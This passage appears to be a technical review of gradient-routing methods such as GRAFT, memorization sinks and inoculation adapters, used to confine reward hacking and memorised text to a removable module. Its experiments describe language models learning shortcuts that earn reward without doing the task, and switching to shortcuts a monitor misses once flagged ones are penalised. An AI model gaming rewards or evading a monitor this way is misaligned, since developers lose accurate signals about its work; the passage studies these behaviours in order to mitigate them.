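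In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. A developer can add a monitor that flags shortcuts and lowers their reward, but shortcuts that the monitor misses still earn the full reward, so the model may switch to those.

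The pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number, because random errors give a model no pattern to exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters against simulated monitors that were wrong at random on 10 or 30 per cent of attempts, and against realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors did as well as or better than the realistic ones.

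### Two adapters and a monitor with a blind spot

GRAFT, a method from Ward and colleagues, trains two adapters on a frozen language model. At the end, the researchers remove the reserved adapter and keep the other. They use the monitor only to decide whether an attempt updates both adapters or just the reserved one, never to change the reward in the task being trained. An attempt that uses a shortcut the monitor misses therefore updates both adapters, including the one they keep.

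This routing required a change to how training scores attempts. Normally, each attempt's reward is compared with the average reward of all attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts. Two flagged shortcuts and one honest success each earn 1, and one failure earns 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, so the success counts as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75. Only these two attempts update the kept adapter, so it would be penalised more than rewarded. Ward and colleagues average over only the unflagged attempts, so the success counts as +0.5 and the failure as −0.5.

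As in the newer gradient-routing experiments on text, the model also trains without its reserved module, usually in a separate setting with no shortcuts.

### An arithmetic task with 8 billion parameters

The largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and a test bed from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and every task allows three kinds of shortcut. The monitor catches the first kind every time and never catches the other two. The clean setting consisted of programming problems. After training, the models took shortcuts of any kind at these rates:

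| Training | Attempts with a shortcut | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | – |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 26% | 3 |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% | 3 |
| GRAFT, reserved adapter removed | 1.6% | 8 |
| GRAFT without the clean setting | 0.4% | 3 |

With no intervention, the model came to use the flagged shortcut on most attempts. The penalty eliminated that shortcut, but the model learned one of the unflagged kinds instead. A developer who had only this monitor would have seen no shortcuts. In *Countdown-Code*, penalties kept shortcuts below 20 per cent and allowed real performance to recover, but applying them required knowing the true status of each attempt.

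GRAFT also made the model better at the task itself. On a version of the task without shortcuts, the trained model solved 16 to 19 percentage points more problems than the starting model (the paper gives both figures). The extra training in a clean setting did not significantly change this result.

This is good evidence that the method works, but it provides very little evidence about capture. With both adapters on, the model took the flagged shortcut on up to 38 per cent of attempts, while the unflagged kinds never became common during training. The reserved adapter therefore had almost no unlabelled instances to take in. The flagged shortcut still earned its full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find another one, whereas the penalty created that pressure.

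GRAFT's advantage also depended on how many tasks allowed shortcuts. When only half of them did, a simpler method called inoculation prompting matched it on both shortcuts and performance. Inoculation prompting instructs or permits the model to take shortcuts during training and drops the instruction afterwards.

Ward and colleagues also gave the trained model programming problems in a similar format. With both adapters on, it took shortcuts on 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 11.5 per cent for the starting model. Most of these shortcuts were of a kind that the arithmetic task doesn't allow. Removing the reserved adapter brought the rate down to 10 per cent. The adapter's tendency to take shortcuts therefore extended to a kind it had never practised in the arithmetic task, as it would have to for the adapter to take in kinds that the labels miss.

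The tendency was sensitive to format, however. When the researchers tried five versions of the prompts that differed more from the training format, the shortcuts persisted in one. In the other four, the rate of shortcuts stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, in six simple environments, with three runs in each. In one environment, the model answers questions about household objects and can earn a bonus by adding any of four needless emphatic words. The monitor flags only three of the four. When they penalised flagged answers, the model consistently used the fourth word.

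Across the six environments, penalties and data filtering both led to high rates of shortcuts, almost all of them unflagged. With GRAFT, both flagged and unflagged shortcuts were close to zero once the reserved adapter was turned off, and the model still improved at its tasks. In some of these environments, the model kept producing unflagged shortcuts throughout training, so the kept adapter could have learned them. These runs are the most direct evidence that seeding with one form of a behaviour can keep another form out of the rest of the network.

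The runs did use the monitor as a reward signal to a small extent. Because the researchers couldn't easily design a suitable clean setting for such a weak model, they trained the kept adapter alone in the same environment for 128 of every 640 attempts, with a penalty on flagged attempts. Without this step, shortcuts stayed rare on average, but that means little because performance on the task fell to near zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

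A variant without a penalty avoids this problem. The clean setting consisted of prompts on which shortcuts earned nothing. GRAFT eliminated shortcuts from the final model even when it trained on 16 ordinary attempts for each clean one. Penalties failed to eliminate them in five of the six environments, even when half of the attempts were clean. The clean prompts may explain some of this variant's improvement at the tasks, but not why only GRAFT eliminated the shortcuts.

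The researchers then added random gaps to the systematic one by discarding some of the monitor's flags at random. GRAFT left fewer shortcuts than a penalty did at every level, even when only one flag in ten was kept, though it often performed worse on the task.

### When the unflagged form dominates

Ward and colleagues had adjusted the environments so that a flagged form would become common if nobody intervened. For three of them, they also reported results from swapping the flagged and unflagged forms. Shortcuts stayed near zero in two of these, but in the third, which was about adding numbers, the final model took them about 60 per cent of the time.

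They attribute the difference to the fraction of shortcuts that the monitor still catches after the swap. The starting frequencies that they list give these fractions for the untrained model:

| Environment | Flagged before the swap | Flagged after the swap | Shortcuts after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about cities | 59% | 41% | near zero |
| Questions with a persona | 33% | 67% | near zero |
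| Adding numbers | 81% | 19% | about 60% |

The fraction of shortcuts the monitor catches at the start cannot be the whole explanation. In the household-objects environment, that fraction was only 20 per cent and the monitor recognised the same three words as in the swapped addition task, yet GRAFT worked. When training ran without intervention in that environment, a flagged word and the unflagged one both became frequent. GRAFT's success probably depends on how much of the behaviour the monitor catches over the whole of training. If the model settles on the unflagged form early, the reserved adapter gets few exclusive updates and has little chance to build a lead.

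### A supervised run with 32 billion parameters

In the largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, without reinforcement learning, to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks that take many steps. Half of the recordings contained shortcuts, and the researchers labelled a random 20 per cent of these. Of the unlabelled recordings, 44 per cent still contained shortcuts. Although few shortcuts had labels, this was again the easier case, because the labelled ones were representative of the rest.

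Each model attempted 99 new tasks once, with a prompt that invited it to look for shortcuts. The model trained with GRAFT took no shortcuts. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each took shortcuts on roughly 30 per cent of tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing did so on about 80 per cent. GRAFT also matched the perfectly filtered model's rate of correct solutions. Each method had only one training run, and zero cases in 99 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

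Capture alone cannot explain this zero. Even if the reserved adapter had captured everything the model learned about shortcuts, removing it should have left a model like the perfectly filtered one, which still accepted the invitation about 30 per cent of the time. So GRAFT must also have suppressed a tendency the original model already had. Perhaps the kept adapter learned to counteract the reserved one, since both were active while the model learned from honest unlabelled recordings. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an explicit instruction is not necessarily desirable.

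Without the invitation, the results were much less clear. Nearly every method, including the two adapters without routing, took shortcuts on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks. Those two adapters also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did.

### Other ways to fail

GRAFT can fail to remove a behaviour, as the swapped addition task shows, and it can also fail to teach the intended one. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model couldn't easily tell which prompts rewarded shortcuts, so it tried shortcuts on every prompt, leaving no honest attempts for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better on this task because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

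Even when honest attempts are common, they update both adapters. Some of the useful skill may end up in the reserved adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed, which could explain why GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

The type of adapter matters too. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA, a widely used type, separated the behaviours less well than adapters with their own neurons. A LoRA adapter adds a correction to an existing weight matrix W. With two of them, the network uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If the corrections could be any matrices, the loss L would depend only on their sum, so that

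$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

on every unflagged attempt. The two adapters would then receive identical gradients however far ahead one of them was, just like two pathways with a single weight each. Real LoRA adapters restrict the form of the corrections, which weakens this effect but may not remove it.

The experiments also don't establish how well GRAFT would work with more realistic monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning runs were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail. Absorption is only one of three reasons they suggest for the method's success, and they describe their evidence for it as weak.

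Cloud and colleagues' earlier result on incomplete supervision needed a stronger comparison. In their small grid world, the agent could see whether an episode was supervised, so it could learn to behave well only in supervised episodes. Other researchers later reproduced the experiment and held out some of the supervised episodes to decide when to stop ordinary training. With 1 per cent of episodes supervised, ordinary training stopped this way performed nearly as well as gradient routing.

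### Seeding without labels

A monitor can flag only what someone has designed it to recognise. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment that tried to use steering vectors instead of labelled attempts. A steering vector is a direction in a network's internal activations, computed as the average difference between the activations for contrasting texts. Here the texts were about 20 pairs of honest and shortcut solutions to programming problems. The experimenter sent an attempt to the reserved adapter if its activations pointed far enough in that direction.

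In a simplified setting, this routing reduced the final model's shortcuts from 32 per cent to zero. But a direction computed from texts about vampires and werewolves also reduced them to zero, and a random direction reduced them to 9 per cent. To save time, the experimenter had added a few ready-made shortcuts to each batch during the first 30 training steps. The model hadn't written these itself, so almost any direction could separate them from its own attempts without detecting shortcuts.

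Once the model had to produce every attempt itself, the method failed. The experimenter rated each direction on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the fraction of flagged attempts that really are shortcuts) with recall (the fraction of shortcuts flagged), giving more weight to precision. Directions in the activations and in the gradients both did poorly:

| Source of the direction | Best score |
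|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves | 0.37 |
| True labels | 0.69 |

The hand-written pairs did no better than the irrelevant ones. Even with true labels, a single direction was a mediocre detector.

A missed shortcut still updates both adapters, so the reserved one can learn from it. The experimenter emphasised precision because a false alarm sends honest work only to the reserved adapter, which the developer will later remove. If half of the 200 stories sent to module A were English, A would learn both languages and would have no advantage on unlabelled Spanish.

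Shilov and colleagues tested false alarms in their bilingual model by labelling some English text as Spanish. When the labels also missed some Spanish, removing the module left less Spanish in the model than data filtering did, for most combinations of the two error rates. The advantage was especially large when the labels covered 40 to 80 per cent of the Spanish. So gradient routing can work despite some false alarms, but the ones tested were random too. A poorly chosen direction might misclassify a whole type of honest work, and the seeded adapter would then specialise in that as well.

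The experimenter also tried seeding through the starting weights, without a detector. One adapter started aligned with the shortcut direction and the other with its opposite, and every attempt could update both. The trained model took shortcuts on 53 per cent of attempts with both adapters on, and on 19.5 per cent with the first adapter off. When the experimenter reversed the two starting directions, the latter rate was almost as low, at 22 per cent. Most of the reduction may therefore have come from removing half of the trained parameters, not from the choice of seed. These were also LoRA adapters, the type that Ward and colleagues found harder to separate.

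Gradients may contain more usable information than a single direction can extract. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradient of each attempt into a short vector and sorted the vectors into two clusters. A language model, standing in for a human expert, then inspected the 16 attempts nearest the centre of each cluster and decided which cluster contained the shortcuts. On logic and programming tasks, the detector's F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was about 80 per cent. Its accuracy fell when more than 90 per cent of attempts were shortcuts, because the clustering method favours groups of similar size. They used the detector to select examples for further training, not to route gradients, so the experiment does not show whether it is precise enough to seed an adapter.

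## Why would the learning go to the seeded module?

In most of the GRAFT experiments, the adapter that the researchers kept had learned little from shortcuts the monitor missed, although those shortcuts could update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. They are easiest to compare by treating what module B learns from unlabelled instances of a behaviour as a product:

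$$\text{learning in B} = \text{number of instances} \times \text{size of each update} \times \text{B's share of it}$$

Each of the three reasons makes one of these factors smaller.

The number of instances can fall only in reinforcement learning. Suppose every shortcut earns 1, and honest attempts earn 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the model is mostly honest, an unflagged shortcut earns 0.5 more than the average attempt, so training strongly reinforces it. Once the model takes a flagged shortcut on 90 per cent of attempts, the average is 0.95, and an unflagged shortcut earns only 0.05 more. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, so this gap does not shrink. Its protection probably comes from the model taking the flagged shortcut so often that it rarely tries the others.

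This explanation fits the arithmetic task, where unflagged shortcuts never became common. It cannot explain the supervised run with the 32-billion-parameter model, because the recorded attempts were fixed in advance. It also cannot explain the small environments in which the model kept producing unflagged shortcuts throughout training.

### Smaller updates or a smaller share

If module A has already learned from the labelled instances to predict the unlabelled ones, little error is left for either module to correct, so each update is smaller. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation. They use "absorption" only for cases where module B's share of the update falls because A already contains features relevant to the behaviour, and the update strengthens those instead of creating new ones in B.

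A small example separates the two effects. Suppose each module reacts to Spanish with a fixed strength and multiplies this reaction by one trainable weight. The network adds the two results. The correct total is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With small steps, each module's contribution grows in proportion to the error times the square of its reaction. B always starts with a contribution of 0 and a reaction of 1:

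| Case | A's reaction | A's contribution at the start | A's share of new learning | Final contributions of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seeding | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Inoculation only | 1 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Absorption only | 3 | 0 | 90% | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Both | 3 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 and 0.02 |

Whether absorption or inoculation acts alone, switching A off leaves a contribution of 0.1, so ablation cannot distinguish the two effects. But A learned 0.9 from the unlabelled stories under absorption and only 0.1 under inoculation.

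Inoculation limits itself because the better A predicts Spanish, the less either module learns from the next story, and A's share of that learning does not rise. Absorption can reinforce itself only if learning also strengthens A's reaction enough to give A a larger share of the next update. This happens in the pathways with three or more weights that start equally small. In the table, the reactions are fixed, so A's share stays at 90 per cent.

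Cloud and colleagues originally used "absorption" for two effects. The first, later called inoculation, is that seeded features reduce the error. They added that absorption might also amplify the features that cause it, and only this second effect is self-reinforcing. Their comparison with DEMix does not help to choose between the two, because an expert that never processes unlabelled examples can produce neither.

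### How one learned feature starves another

Research on gradient starvation explains in more detail how reduced error can block learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. In the paper's setting, every example in a class contains one informative feature, and only some contain a second. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. To demonstrate this, the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, trained a network on them, and tested it on unaltered pictures.

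The later paper *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the effect for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and for predicting the next token. With two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is how strongly the network favours the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.018 at m = 4. If one feature alone brings m to 4, the gradient for every other feature in that example is about 28 times smaller than at the start.

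The paper defines starvation by what the network has learned at the end of training. If zⱼ* is the network's final response to feature j, and sᵢ is the strength of feature i in the network's initial representation of the data, then feature i starves feature j when

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making feature i stronger weakens the network's response to feature j. The paper proves this for two features of unequal strength that occur together in some examples but not all. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its features hardly change during training.

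In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. It used both axes to form a curved boundary when the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, but relied on the horizontal axis alone when a small shift made a straight boundary just possible. Longer training, Adam, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units) did not restore the curved boundary. Another experiment coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the right class in most training images but the wrong class in most test images. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 23.7 per cent. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which limits how far the strong feature can reduce the error, raised it to 68.4 per cent. The researchers tuned all the methods using the test images, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about performance in practice.

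If A's features already predict Spanish well, then B's features for Spanish should starve in the same way. But A's own unlearned features starve too, so starvation gives A no advantage in learning the rest. Starvation also requires the old feature to work on the new example. If A's fairy-tale features predict a detective story badly, the error is still large and B can learn from it. Because the proof treats features as nearly fixed, it leaves out the growth in A's features that self-reinforcement would require.

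### A module that cannot learn can still protect the rest

The clearest evidence for inoculation comes from modules that cannot absorb anything because they are frozen. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one adapter on an unwanted trait and freeze it. With the frozen adapter attached, they train a second adapter on data that shows both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. They then remove the first adapter.

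In one test, the training data was French text encoded with a letter-shift cipher, and the frozen adapter already implemented the cipher. The finished model had learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. Across nine such tests in five model families, the method generally suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but also weakened the wanted one somewhat. The averages are quite uncertain, so the method's advantage over others may be small.

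Two further results support the inoculation account. First, attaching the frozen adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second stage, as it should if the adapter already predicts part of the data. Second, the effect depended on the adapter's content. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had about as little effect as no adapter, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait less than the matching one did. But in six of the tests, an adapter trained on a different collection of texts worked about as well on average as one trained on the same collection.

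Riché and colleagues also suggest a possibility that the product at the start of this section doesn't cover. Whatever the second adapter still learns about the unwanted trait may build on the first adapter and be useless without it. B's update could then be large, and B could take a large share of it, even if B can't show the behaviour alone. The somewhat surprising effect of the unrelated adapter may have a similar cause, if the model learns to show its traits only when that adapter is present.

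Ward and colleagues used a frozen adapter of this kind as a comparison in their supervised run. They trained it on the labelled shortcuts, froze it, and then trained the other adapter on the unlabelled recordings. GRAFT did better, so they conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter "is not the whole story".

This is some evidence against inoculation as the full explanation, but it does not show that absorption occurred. Under GRAFT, the reserved adapter keeps learning from unlabelled shortcuts, so it may get better at predicting them and inoculate the other adapter more strongly, even if the two always share each update equally. The order of the data also differed, because the frozen adapter was trained on labelled shortcuts before the rest of the training instead of alongside it. With only one run per method, chance could also explain part of the difference.

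### What the gradients show

If absorption occurs, the gradient from an unlabelled instance should change A more than B. Shilov and colleagues tested this on their bilingual model by running test stories through the trained network without masks. For each group of parameters, they computed a relative gradient, which is the overall size of the gradient divided by the overall size of the parameters.

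Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved module than in the rest of the network, and English stories did the opposite. The module's relative gradients were also much larger for Spanish than for English, while those in the rest of the network were only slightly larger for English. Shilov and colleagues interpret this as confirming that the localisation is self-reinforcing.

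The measurement supports a weaker conclusion, because the model had trained with every Spanish story labelled and the masks alone could have produced the specialisation. The test stories stood in for unlabelled ones, but the model had never trained on unlabelled Spanish, which could have strengthened or weakened the module's lead. A single measurement at the end of training also cannot show whether the module's share had been rising.

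Dividing the gradient by parameter norm also favours the small module, which had one thirty-second of the neurons and attention heads in each layer. If individual parameters are typically about the same size in both groups, the norm of the rest is √31, or about 5.6, times that of the module. With equal relative gradients, the rest would therefore receive a gradient 5.6 times as large. The module could have a clearly larger relative gradient while most of the absolute change happened elsewhere. Adam also rescales the gradients, which further complicates the comparison.

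Shilov and colleagues point out that if Spanish produces sizeable gradients in the rest of the network, the rest should learn Spanish from unlabelled stories, yet it learned very little. They suspect this is because of the direction of the gradients. The rest might, for instance, be adjusting to features of storytelling that both languages share.

Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in exploratory experiments in toy environments and did not find a strong one. They published no figures, so it is hard to say how much the results count against absorption. They also added adapters to a finished model and used monitors with blind spots, and these differences in set-up could matter.

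Roland and colleagues use absorption in the narrow sense to explain their half-labelled experiment, but they did not measure how the updates divided between the modules. So the evidence for absorption is mostly indirect, while inoculation has direct experimental support.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Preempting exploration is the easiest explanation to isolate. Researchers could record the attempts from one reinforcement learning run and train several new models on those same attempts. The number of unflagged shortcuts would then be the same for every method, so any remaining protection would have to come from something other than preempted exploration.

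Researchers could separate inoculation from absorption by copying a network partway through training and continuing to train both copies on the same unlabelled data, with A frozen in one of them. In the small example, freezing A under inoculation leaves B to correct the whole remaining error of 0.2, so B's final contribution is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Under absorption, A has contributed nothing when it is frozen, so B's final contribution is 1 instead of 0.1. Unlike the networks in the comparison with a separately trained adapter, the two copies would have the same training history until A is frozen.

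Following the direction of updates would show where useful learning takes place. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on new Spanish stories, and let Δθ_A and Δθ_B be the changes that one training step actually makes to the two modules. For a small step,

$$\Delta L \approx g_A\cdot\Delta\theta_A + g_B\cdot\Delta\theta_B$$

If the first term is −0.03 and the second −0.01, then A accounts for three quarters of the improvement, even if B's parameters changed more. An update at right angles to the gradient adds zero to its term, however large it is. Δθ is the step after Adam's rescaling, so the measure uses the actual parameter changes instead of inferring them from the gradients. Repeating the calculation for B with A switched off would show whether B's update still helps without A.

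Another test is to vary the size of the seed while keeping the unlabelled data the same. Shilov and colleagues varied the labelled fraction of a fixed amount of Spanish, so a smaller seed always came with more unlabelled text. Researchers could instead label 50, 100 or 200 stories and add the same 800 unlabelled ones each time. If seeding only inoculates, a larger seed leaves both modules with less to learn but doesn't change A's share of the new learning. In the small example, raising A's starting contribution from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts its gain from 0.4 to 0.1, but its share remains one half. If seeding strengthens A's reaction, A's share rises with the size of the seed, from 50 per cent when the reaction is 1 to 80 per cent when it is 2 and 90 per cent when it is 3.

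If a larger seed gave A a larger share of the learning, that would show absorption, but not a self-reinforcing process. Showing self-reinforcement would require A's share to keep rising after the labelling stopped, on a steady mixture of unlabelled stories.

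## When do competing gradients spread a behaviour across modules?

In the running example, the unlabelled Spanish stories are mixed with English ones, which update many of the same parameters. Module B learns some of the features it needs for Spanish from the English stories, because the two languages share those features. Where the languages need different features, English updates may erase what B has learned about Spanish or, if the gate is trained, push it to send the languages to different modules.

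### Features that other tasks also need

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied this kind of overlap with memorised text. They trained a model with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. The model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. The researchers then switched off the neurons they had identified as most responsible for the repeated stories, but this either left much of the memorised text in place or made the model worse at new stories. One of their two methods for finding these neurons did work well when the repeated stories contained strings of random tokens.

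A proof for a two-layer linear network offers an explanation. With suitable starting weights and very small steps, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even without a penalty on large weights. Suppose a repeated story activates nine general features and one feature unique to it, all with strength 1, and the output for that story has to rise by 1. If the weights start close to zero, raising only the unique feature's weight by 1 adds about 1 to the sum of squares, while raising all ten weights by 0.1 changes the output by the same amount but adds only about 0.1. Gradient descent raises all ten weights equally because they have the same gradient.

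In the theorem, the network's general solution uses k independent directions, and the output for the memorised text must change by Δ. Storing the change in a separate direction adds ‖Δ‖² to the squared sum. Spreading it over the general directions adds at most 2‖Δ‖²/k, which is smaller when k is greater than 2. The theorem assumes the general solution has small weights and the network can spread the change without spoiling its other predictions. It rules out a complete separation of memorised text from general features but does not determine how much they overlap.

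The same bias should send part of the learning from unlabelled Spanish stories to the plot and dialogue features that B learned from English.

### Blocked updates and co-adaptation

Gradient masks can prevent this spread. Ghosal and colleagues tested a strict version in which the repeated stories updated only one group of neurons and all other stories updated only the rest, the general neurons. Both groups were active for every story. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary model and ended with a clearly higher loss on new stories, even with all its neurons on. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which made up 39 per cent of all the stories shown.

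Switching off the reserved neurons raised the loss on new stories further, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which neurons trained on separate data come to depend on one another. Suppose that A has learned the repeated stories and, as a side effect, adds 0.2 to the output for every other story. If the correct output is 1, B learns to contribute 0.8. B has never learned from a repeated story, but the network's output without A is now 0.8 instead of 1. If B removes a fraction γ of the remaining error at each step, the shortfall after N steps is

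$$0.2\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)^N\big)$$

which rises towards 0.2.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general result for a linear network whose inputs all overlap somewhat. Their lower bound on the damage from removal is proportional to Nγ(1−γ)^N, which grows for only about the first 1/γ steps and then shrinks. The theorem therefore guarantees some damage, but not that the damage keeps growing for as long as it did in the experiment.

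If A is off while B learns, B does not come to rely on A. This is one reason to train the network partly without its module, as Shilov et al. and Roland et al. do.

### Neurons that other texts rarely change

As a remedy, Ghosal and colleagues divide the neurons in each layer into shared ones, which are always on, and a pool of "memorization sinks". Each text has an identifier that turns on the same part of the pool whenever the text appears, while the rest stays off. They block no gradients during training, and afterwards they remove the whole pool.

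In the story experiment, the pool contained 30 per cent of the neurons, and each text used 30 per cent of the pool. There were far fewer pool neurons than texts, so each pool neuron was active for many texts. But a given text's pool neurons were each active for only about 30 per cent of the other texts, while the shared neurons were active for all of them.

This difference matters because training on other texts partly overwrites what a network has memorised. The researchers followed one story that recurred every 40 steps. In an ordinary network, the loss on this story swung widely until late in training, as the network repeatedly learned the story and partly forgot it. In a network with a pool, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

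With the pool removed, the network predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66 per cent of the loss of a model that had never memorised them, compared with almost zero for ordinary training. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text, and repeated 5,000 children's stories in the training data. Removing the pool closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models then predicted new stories at least about as well as a model that had seen each story only once.

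The shared neurons therefore still held much of the memorised text. The method also depends on consistent identifiers. In the small-scale experiments, it still worked when a repeated story's identifier changed at random on up to 10 per cent of its appearances, but it isolated much less at 50 per cent. It also broke down when each text used 70 per cent of the pool, probably because too many other texts then changed each neuron.

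Forgetting between appearances also occurs outside this set-up. *Hubble* (2025) describes language models given certain passages 256 times during a limited part of training. Memorisation rose while the repetitions continued, peaked after the last one and then declined.

Not every memorised text needs protection from other updates, however. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. They calculated whether an update from other data would raise or lower the loss on a memorised text. For texts that appeared more than five times in the training data, other updates began to raise the loss after about 256 steps and continued to do so until the end of training. For texts that appeared five times or fewer, the average effect was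 close to zero.

A rare text can apparently stay in shared parameters if the model stores it along directions that training on other data does not change. The evidence is limited to 32 texts of each kind per model, and Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates at saved checkpoints because they did not have the original updates.

### A gain at each visit and a loss in between

A small model shows how much protection a group of neurons needs. Suppose a text returns at regular intervals, and the shared neurons and the pool add up their contributions to its prediction. At each visit, group i gains gᵢ times the remaining error e. Between visits, it loses a fraction fᵢ of its strength sᵢ. In the long run the gain and the loss are equal, so gᵢe = fᵢsᵢ, and right after a visit

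$$\frac{s_{\text{pool}}}{s_{\text{shared}}} = \frac{g_{\text{pool}}/f_{\text{pool}}}{g_{\text{shared}}/f_{\text{shared}}}$$

The pool holds most of the memory if its ratio of gain to fraction forgotten is larger than that of the shared neurons.

For example, suppose 40 other texts come between visits, and each erases 5 per cent of the memory in the neurons it activates. The shared neurons are active for all 40 texts and lose 87 per cent of their strength. The pool neurons are active for only 12 and lose 46 per cent. If both groups gain the same amount at each visit, the pool holds 65 per cent of the memory right after a visit and 89 per cent of what is left just before the next.

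Assuming equal gains favours the pool, because the story experiment had almost eight shared neurons for every active pool neuron. If the gains are proportional to the neuron counts, the pool holds only about 20 per cent after a visit and half before the next one. This could partly explain why removing the pool did not remove all the memorised text.

If no other text changes the pool, it keeps learning more of the memory until no error remains. The shared neurons then forget their part and can't relearn it without an error, so the pool ends up holding the whole memory. Something like this may have happened in the story experiment, where the loss on repeated stories, measured without the pool, began to rise again late in training.

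Ghosal and colleagues' own analysis uses a fixed loss per text instead of a percentage. In simplified form, a text visited k times in N steps gains G at each visit, and every other text that activates a neuron subtracts d. If a pool neuron is active for a fraction ρ of the other texts, a memory builds up in the pool but not in the shared neurons when

$$\rho < \frac{Gk}{d\,(N-k)} < 1$$

The loss d is larger when other texts produce similar activations, so memorised text that closely resembles the rest of the data needs more protection.

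All of this applies only to features that training on other texts overwrites. If a feature is also useful for other texts, training on them strengthens it between visits, and the shared neurons learn it whether or not there is a pool. In the Spanish example, A should gradually collect the vocabulary and grammar that English updates erase from B, provided A is off for most English stories.

With a trained gate, this protection can reinforce itself. When the gate sends less English to A, A forgets less Spanish and does better on the next Spanish story. Ghosal and colleagues did not test this, because their identifiers fixed the routing in advance. They also isolated individual texts rather than a behaviour learned from many texts.

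### When opposed gradients separate and when they cancel

Sometimes two kinds of input require opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose Spanish stories push a weight towards 1 and English stories push it towards −1. If a single module processes both equally often, the gradients cancel at zero and the module learns neither.

Suppose A and B now have one such weight each, starting at w and −w, with w slightly above zero. A gate sends a fraction q of the Spanish stories to A and the same fraction of the English stories to B. A's weight then moves towards 2q − 1. If q stays at one half, the small difference between the modules disappears. But Spanish stories have a slightly lower loss in A, so if the gate also learns, q rises and the two weights move further apart.

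Let z be the log-odds of q, κ the gate's learning rate and 1 the modules' learning rate. Close to the balanced state,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{z}{2} - w, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{\kappa w}{2}$$

The difference grows for any κ above zero, at the rate (√(1+κ) − 1)/2. Growing by a factor of 2.7 takes about 5 units of time with κ = 1 and about 400 with κ = 0.01. If the gate's scores also decay at a rate γ, the modules separate only if κ is above 4γ. A gate that is slow or whose scores decay quickly can therefore leave opposed gradients cancelling inside both modules for a long time.

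The gate must also be able to tell the inputs apart. If Spanish and English stories have the same internal representation, the gate sends the same fraction of each to A, where their gradients cancel.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a harder problem. The inputs come in clusters, and each cluster has its own task plus a component common to all clusters. The common component's coefficients sum to zero across clusters, so it cancels in an ordinary network, which treats all the data as one problem and fails to detect the clusters. In a mixture of experts, random starting differences start the experts learning different clusters' tasks, and one update then aligns the gate with each cluster's average input.

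This shows that routing can resolve a conflict that a single network cannot. But Kawata and colleagues train the experts and the gate in separate phases, reset the experts in between and change the routing rule halfway through, so the proof does not cover the usual joint training.

Whether a seeded module keeps a behaviour to itself depends largely on which inputs conflict. Conflict between Spanish and English drives English out of A and helps A capture Spanish, but conflict among Spanish inputs can split the behaviour across modules. If Spanish fairy tales need old-fashioned verb forms where detective stories need modern ones, the gate can lower the loss by sending the detective stories to B. Under a label rule, unlabelled stories of both kinds reach both modules, so the network can resolve the conflict only by learning features that distinguish the two kinds.

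### Even use without specialisation

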